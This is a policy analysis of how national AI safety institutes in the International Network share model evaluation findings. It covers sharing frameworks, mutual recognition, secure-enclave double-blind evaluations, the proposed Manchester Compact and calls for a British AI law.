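Since Britain became coordinator, the network has mainly produced written guidance. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), its first document on best practice, came out when members met in Seoul in July. It is meant mainly for independent testers and explains how to choose existing tests, run them and find faults in them. It doesn't cover testing safeguards, testing agents, or measuring how much a model helps people with a task. UK AISI and CAISI most need special access for these kinds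 of test, so the guidance is of limited use for confidential work. Members plan to address agent testing next.

The network's institutes have not agreed on what testers should disclose. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists this among the questions still open after the San Diego meeting. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute then proposed that testers be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold dangerous details, such as test questions about biological weapons or effective ways round safeguards. This is sensible advice on what to publish, but it doesn't settle the harder question of what one institute may tell another in private.

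### What moves between pairs of members

Exchanges of more sensitive information are more likely between two members than among all ten. Checking one other institute's security and agreeing on terms with it is much easier than doing so with nine, and a developer has only one extra recipient to consider. In the only publicly confirmed transfer of findings on an unreleased model, UK AISI sent US AISI its results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, before the Network existed.

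Britain has since made agreements with smaller partners, including an AI security partnership with Canada. In May 2026 it signed a memorandum with Australia, under which the two countries aim to share information and expertise on emerging AI capabilities and risks and how to test for them. According to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), Australia was still setting up its institute at the time, so little information can have passed between the institutes at first. The published aims don't mention developers' secrets or access to models.

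### How other members get access

Members without a leading developer in their own country have mostly made agreements directly with the companies. Such an agreement counts as parallel access if the company provides a model, but several promise only information.

Japan's agreements are among the most modest. Its institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic in 2025 and another with OpenAI on 29 May 2026. According to Japan AISI's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026), the institute and OpenAI agreed to exchange views on safety in particular industries, share insights on testing methods and continue discussing cybersecurity. The summary doesn't mention access to any model, released or not.

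Australia obtained a stronger promise from Anthropic, which agreed in a memorandum with the government to share its findings on emerging capabilities and risks with Australia's institute and to take part in joint safety and security evaluations. The evaluations could involve unreleased models, but Anthropic did not promise this in its announcement. The memorandum, which the Australian Government (2026) published on 1 April, is a statement of "shared understanding and intent". Anthropic announced AU$3 million in partnerships with Australian research institutions at the same time, so the safety work was part of a broader relationship. A country that matters less to the company's plans might find it harder to get similar terms.

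In April 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced that the country's AI safety institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was preparing a report on them, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). "Protocols" could mean confidential safeguards or only the company's internal procedures, and the word doesn't suggest that the institute received a model.

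Canada got access to Claude Mythos Preview through its cybersecurity agency. The Logic had reported that no Canadian department was on Anthropic's access list, although UK AISI had already tested the model. On 2 June, Solomon confirmed that the government had joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing (Global News, 2026). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security would hold the access, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*. It isn't clear whether Canada's AI safety institute could also use the model.

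Canada and Britain were both members of the Network throughout this time, but membership evidently didn't give Canada the access that Britain had. Canadian officials could read what UK AISI published about Mythos Preview, but they had to get the model itself from Anthropic. Access through Anthropic was also uncertain, since ten days after Solomon's announcement the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals from the newer Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

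South Korea and Singapore's joint test showed that members can do useful work without special access, since it needed only models they could probably obtain as customers. The European Union is in a stronger position because its AI Office can demand information from developers under the AI Act. The Office also brings technical staff to the Network, and the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) notes that it was one of only three members to run the hacking tests in July 2025. But the Office can't freely share what it learns through its legal powers, because Article 78(5) of the Act limits exchanges of confidential information with countries outside the EU.

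## Proposals for what each partner government should receive

The Network's mission statement lets members share test results "as appropriate", but no institute appears to have published a rule for deciding what is appropriate. Researchers proposed several rules around the time of the Network's first meeting in November 2024. They broadly agreed that institutes should share their methods and protect model weights. They differed more over test results, which partner governments often want most.

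### The fullest proposal

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts 14 kinds of information by whether the two institutes should share them with the rest of the Network.

| Recommendation | Kinds of information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons from running an institute, and its strategy; standards for testing; standards for managing risk; testing software; definitions of an AI incident |
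| Decide case by case | Early research on safety and testing; detailed test methods; risk estimates and forecasts; results of pre-release tests, if shared after release; results of post-release tests |
| Withhold from the Network | Reports of cyber incidents at developers; results of pre-release tests, if shared before release; access to unreleased models; proprietary information such as weights and training data |

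The default group carries little risk because it contains no company secrets and would be of little use to an attacker. It could also save newer institutes a lot of work. Shared definitions of an incident, for example, would make it easier to set up international incident reporting later. Standards for managing risk could help governments agree on how likely a danger is, even if each still decides how much risk to accept.

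Deciding which governments should receive detailed test methods is harder. These methods would let more institutes test for dangerous abilities, but they include techniques for drawing out those abilities, which a criminal could also use. A leaked risk estimate can also cause harm, because it may give someone a reason to break into a particular model. Who should receive test results depends largely on how detailed they are and whether the model has already been released.

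Thurnherr would withhold the last group because a leak could help a rival company or state, or damage the developer's trust in the institute. For example, a report on a cyber-attack at a developer might reveal weaknesses that a thief could use to steal a model. But partners would want to know about the attack, so Thurnherr accepts that institutes could share a less detailed version.

Under the procedure, an institute that has information worth sharing asks whether the information might include company secrets, and whether a leak could advance sensitive AI research or endanger national security. If both answers are no, the institute shares the information. If either is yes, it withholds the information from the Network for now, though it may still tell a trusted ally. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, the institute decides according to its own country's priorities.

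Under this procedure, the American institute would probably treat a named score for an unreleased model as a company secret. It would withhold the score from the Network but could consider sharing it with Britain. After the model's release, the institute would decide case by case whether to share the score. Before release, it might also decide case by case whether to share a warning that left out the company and the exact score.

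This procedure is easy to use, but it gives too little weight to how useful the information is. A warning about biological weapons and a routine mathematics score can be treated the same way, because any "yes" about risk blocks sharing either one. Neither question covers whether the developer has consented, though consent would remove much of the commercial objection. The release date is also a rough dividing line, since Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to dozens of organisations without releasing it to the public. Thurnherr acknowledged that the categories were broad and that institutes would need to revise the framework often.

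### Other recommendations

Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) were somewhat keener on sharing test results. Their paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, was *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, and it drew on an early version of Thurnherr's list. They argued that sharing results would keep every institute informed even if only some could test the models. They said an institute might prefer to withhold some information, such as details of a model's architecture and techniques for drawing out its abilities.

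They also suggested sharing the information through secure channels, like those used to exchange information across borders by financial intelligence units, which look into suspicious payments. Full members of the Network would need strong cybersecurity and would have access to all its shared resources, while countries with newer programmes would have access to only some. Methods for testing national security risks might go only to institutes whose governments already share intelligence. Britain, Canada and Australia would then be more likely than Kenya to receive American methods, because they belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States.

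In *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the Washington think tank CSIS was more cautious, warning that the law might limit the sharing of sensitive model information. It advised members to do a few achievable projects well, starting with a research agenda and then a common approach to testing. It also warned that proving a product safe by ten measures in ten jurisdictions would be inefficient and often too expensive. Microsoft funded the report and would benefit from fewer duplicate tests, but the point is still reasonable.

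### Mutual recognition

*Safer together*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, makes the most far-reaching proposal for reducing duplicate testing. It suggests mutual recognition, under which one institute's test of a model would also count in other member countries. Developers would face fewer requests, and institutes could specialise in different subjects.

Mutual recognition could require relatively little disclosure. If Canada's institute accepted a British test, it might need only the conclusion, the method and the model version. But it would need a lot of confidence in the British testers, because it would no longer be checking their work.

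Singapore and South Korea got very different results for the same agent, which suggests that institutes aren't ready to recognise each other's test results. If these two had to, the country that tested first would in effect decide for both. A developer could also take its model to whichever institute had the most favourable set-up.

There is also little to recognise now, because most members don't require a test before release. A narrower arrangement that might work sooner is for institutes to accept each other's results on abilities that matter everywhere, such as hacking, after running a few of the same public challenges to check that their methods agree. Each country could still test how a model behaves in its own languages and under its own laws.

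Specialisation is risky even if the tests are good. The essay warns that political shifts or diplomatic tensions could end cooperation between institutes. An institute that had stopped its own biology testing because a partner did it well might then need many months to rebuild its team.

### Arguments for wider sharing

Wider sharing would save institutes and developers effort, but some duplication is worthwhile, as the conflicting British and American hacking results for o1 showed. Thurnherr also warned of a "monoculture" in which every institute relies on the same research and so makes the same mistakes.

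Shared findings could also help countries agree on standards. Without agreement, a developer might move to wherever the rules are weakest. But institutes can develop most standards using public models, as the Network already does, so the need for common standards is a better reason to share methods than to share confidential information.

The strongest argument for sharing is that governments need early warning of dangerous abilities. With a few days' notice, even a small country can ask its hospitals to install urgent updates early. Many governments might not be able to do much more than that, and a longer report could add risk, which is a good reason to keep the warning short.

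*Britain sets AI safety standards*, from CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, notes that governments don't want to depend on companies' own claims or on classified American assessments. It reports that UK AISI was the only non-American body with access to judge the safety of Claude Mythos, and that the institute published an evaluation within a week. Publishing the evaluation made it available to every government at once, without separate agreements, but it could include only what was safe for attackers to read.

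### Arguments against wider sharing

Each new recipient is another place where information can leak. Suppose each of nine institutes independently has a 2% chance of leaking a finding. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. Because the harm depends on what leaks, that risk might be acceptable for a rough score but would not be for a working attack. Institutes can therefore share rough findings widely and send the dangerous details to one partner or none.

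A leaked finding can also help attackers, since test results could, as Thurnherr notes, point malicious people towards methods they hadn't considered. But attackers can try a public model themselves, and defenders without the finding may not know what to prepare for. UK AISI evidently thought that publishing its broad results on Mythos Preview was worth the risk. This argument supports sharing general statements about a model's abilities, but it doesn't justify sending out instructions for exploiting an unfixed flaw.

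Sharing information could also cause commercial harm. A rival that learned of a model's strengths before launch could change its plans, and an investor could trade on the information. This concern matters most when the recipient's country has its own AI companies, as France does, or when officials see AI partly as a contest between nations. But most members have no company close to the American leaders, and a sender can often remove the commercially useful details. For example, a Kenyan official preparing for new kinds of fraud doesn't need to know how Anthropic trained its model.

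The hardest objection to answer is that developers may respond to sharing by giving the institutes less. Adan and colleagues warned that companies might be less willing to make voluntary agreements if they knew the results would be shared. But Anthropic gave both institutes a newer model a few months after UK AISI passed on its results in June 2024. The White House's request is a better explanation for the withholding of Mythos 5.1 than any objection to sharing.

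There appears to be no public case of a developer reducing an institute's access because it shared too much with an ally, but this is only mildly reassuring because known transfers are rare. Developers might be more willing to approve sharing in advance if partners requested fewer tests of their own in return.

### What a sender needs to know about a partner

Trust involves several separate questions, and the "trusted partners" with whom officials often say they share information may do well on one and badly on another.

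#### Can it keep a secret?

A sender can check who would read a finding, where the partner would store it, whether the partner records each person's access, and how the partner handled its last security failure. These details are more informative than the government's general reputation.

Britain's recent security record is mixed. The UK AI Security Institute failed to contain a test in July 2026, though there is no public sign that a developer's secrets leaked. In October, the institute acknowledged that it still had some security work to do.

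Attackers also hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's welfare system. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked for a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The attack doesn't show that UK AISI's own systems are weak, but if UK AISI circulates an American finding around government, attackers could get it by breaching the least secure department that holds it. Findings sent to the American institute carry a similar risk because its taskforce includes more than ten agencies.

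#### Will it use the information only for the agreed purpose?

A partner's powers and official aims are the best public evidence of how it would use shared information. When CSIS compared the institutes' stated functions in 2024, only the EU's AI Office had a regulatory role. A developer might worry that a safety warning sent to the AI Office would lead to an investigation. The American institute can't fine anyone, but its tasks include opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, so American officials might use a British finding in a trade dispute.

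A written limit on how a partner government may use the information would help, especially if a developer could enforce it in court. But it wouldn't stop an official from remembering what they had read when they later worked on a new law. A sender worried about this can describe the danger without naming the company.

#### Will it pass the information on?

A partner's past behaviour is a poor guide to what it should receive, because outsiders rarely see whether it has passed information on. The public knows about the June 2024 transfer only because Anthropic announced it. A partner with no known breaches may have had some that nobody noticed.

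The sender can reduce its uncertainty by asking for a list of everyone who will receive the finding, including other agencies in the same government. It can also share something harmless first and see whether the partner follows the rules. If it gives each recipient slightly different wording, it has a better chance of tracing a leak.

#### Will it still be a partner next year?

American policy on British access changed at least twice in the second half of 2026. The British journalist Manthorpe wrote in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that the June export order had already caused "a major panic among non-US thinkers on AI". British priorities can shift quickly too. Manthorpe reported that AI was not a priority for Burnham shortly before he became Prime Minister. By the end of November, Burnham had promised to put it at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency.

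A sender should consider how long the information will stay sensitive, because its relationship with the recipient could deteriorate. A score for a model that launches next week soon loses most of its commercial value, while a safeguard design may stay sensitive for years. A recipient may come to depend on findings that could stop without notice, so it should keep some ability to test models itself.

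#### Matching the information to the partner

UK AISI may have good reason to send different information to different governments. The EU's AI Office has skilled testers but can also penalise developers, so a warning that doesn't name the developer might suit it better than a full report. Australia shares intelligence with Britain and the United States, but its institute is new. It could receive test methods now and more sensitive findings once it has shown that it can protect them. The American institute could perhaps receive detailed British findings about American models, provided that UK AISI knows which other agencies will see them.

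### Ways to share less and still learn

#### Methods, conclusions and people

An institute can send a partner public tasks and testing software, such as UK AISI's Inspect, instead of its findings. The partner may have no model to test until launch day, but it can then start testing immediately instead of spending weeks preparing. The institute would still have to withhold its most sensitive tasks and techniques.

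The sender can also share a conclusion without the transcripts. A useful summary would give the model's result, the number of attempts, the tools the model had, any known faults in the test and the testers' confidence in the result. But the partner couldn't check whether a failure was due to the model or a broken tool.

The sender's staff could make up for some of this by answering the partner's questions from the transcripts. UK AISI's Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators check their interpretation against a transcript, might help them answer faster. For a serious finding, one of the partner's experts could read the transcripts at the sender's office without taking a copy.

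Seconding staff for longer would build more understanding. CSIS suggested research exchanges as an early step because they are fairly cheap, and *Safer together* also recommends exchanging staff. Visitors can learn how colleagues judge a strange result, which is hard to put in a report. Visitors also take home what they learn, so the developer should know if they will see its information, and American export rules may apply. Institutes can avoid most of these problems by having visitors work only on methods and public models.

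#### A secret test on a secret model

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read it. An institute could use one to run a private test on a private model without showing the test to the model's owner or seeing the model itself.

Before sending anything, each side asks the enclave for a signed record of its software and checks it against the software they agreed to use. The developer then sends in the model, the institute sends in the test, and both approve the code that will run. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever the two sides chose, and shuts down.

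In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues described a small 2024 trial of this approach by OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic. OpenMined's PySyft software managed the process. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows from the biology dataset CAMEL-bio stood in for UK AISI's confidential data.

Each side also supplied a fake version of its material so a researcher could write the test code without seeing the original. Staff then reviewed the code, and an enclave on Microsoft's cloud ran it. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. People's approval took far longer than the computing, which took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that time.

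The trial showed that two organisations could complete the steps together, but OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial didn't reach the main goal of protecting both sides' actual confidential material. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which Anthropic would not want for an unreleased Claude model. Larger models need many chips, and the timing of messages between those chips might reveal something about the model.

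*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a later test with real secrets, in which outside testers examined a Google Gemini model without showing Google their questions. AVERI, an American organisation that evaluates AI, used unpublished questions from the industry group MLCommons on subjects including weapons, cyber-attacks and self-harm. Singapore's institute used private questions about harmful content in Singapore. The testers could not see the model's weights.

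*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the enclave protects both sides only if the cloud company and the chip maker don't work together to break it. Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its services also signed and verified the record of the software, so Singapore still had to place considerable trust in the company it was hiding its questions from. Testers also could not inspect all of Google's code, because some of it was proprietary. Running the enclave on another company's cloud, with an independent check of the software, would make the arrangement more convincing.

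The test used a single graphics chip and a fairly small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The largest models would need a cluster of protected chips, which the team has not yet demonstrated.

With those improvements, Canada's institute could run its own secret questions on an unreleased American model without asking UK AISI for its findings. This would be a safer form of parallel access, but the developer would still have to take part, and the enclave couldn't stop Canada from leaking the score afterwards. The enclave would also suit a fixed set of questions better than UK AISI's safeguards testing, in which testers adjust their approach based on how the model responds.

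American researchers may also adopt the method. NIST plans to use PySyft in its research with OpenMined and to draw on the results for voluntary standards. If the British and American institutes used the same system, a developer would need to check it only once.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Burnham announced that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during its G20 presidency in 2027. He proposed four aims:

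- People should be able to tell when AI goes wrong and step in.
- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

UK AISI is to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham said he was opening up UK AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. That could mean training foreign testers and giving them software, which wouldn't require developers' consent. If it means testing models for other governments, UK AISI would need to agree with developers on what those governments could see. The announcement doesn't mention confidential findings.

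The Compact could reduce the need for onward sharing if developers agreed to report risks and incidents directly to many governments. It is less suitable for exchanging secrets because the G20 includes China and Russia. Britain and the United States would be very unlikely to send either country details of an unfixed flaw in an American model.

Even a modest agreement may be difficult to reach. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that in September every G20 member backed an American approach that favours existing regulators over new AI watchdogs. The supporters included China and Russia, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). Burnham's plan doesn't necessarily conflict with that approach, since existing bodies could do the independent checks, but governments that want few new rules may resist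 firm duties on developers.

Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* ("'Coalition of the Willing' for AI", 2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles. A smaller coalition could exchange sensitive findings more safely than the whole G20, but without the United States it would lack the country where most leading developers are based.

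Burnham hopes for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he acknowledged governments might have to start on safeguards sooner because AI is developing so fast.

### Calls for a British AI law

Two parliamentary committees want Britain to go beyond voluntary agreements. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI law and an oversight body "with teeth" (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). In its November reply, the government emphasised the role of existing regulators.

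The other committee, Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, dealt with UK AISI's position more directly. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British policy, and warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see new models before release or learn about incidents. The committee also asked for evidence on Britain's role in securing a global convention on AI safety in 2027.

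A legal right to test models would weaken the argument that developers give institutes less when governments share information, because developers could no longer refuse access. Thurnherr had already noted that an institute with stronger powers would depend less on companies' goodwill. But the committee acknowledged that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, outside Britain's reach. If Britain made testing a condition of sale, a company might delay its launch there, or the US government might forbid it to hand over the model.

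Governments often accept stricter secrecy rules for information that companies must provide, as the EU did in its AI Act. A British law that gave UK AISI access to confidential model information but didn't mention foreign governments could therefore leave partners such as Canada with less information than a voluntary agreement would. Parliament could avoid this by stating which findings UK AISI may share, with whom, and how quickly it must ask the developer to identify trade secrets.

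That choice may not come soon. Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British AI bill, and the government has set no timetable for the bill.
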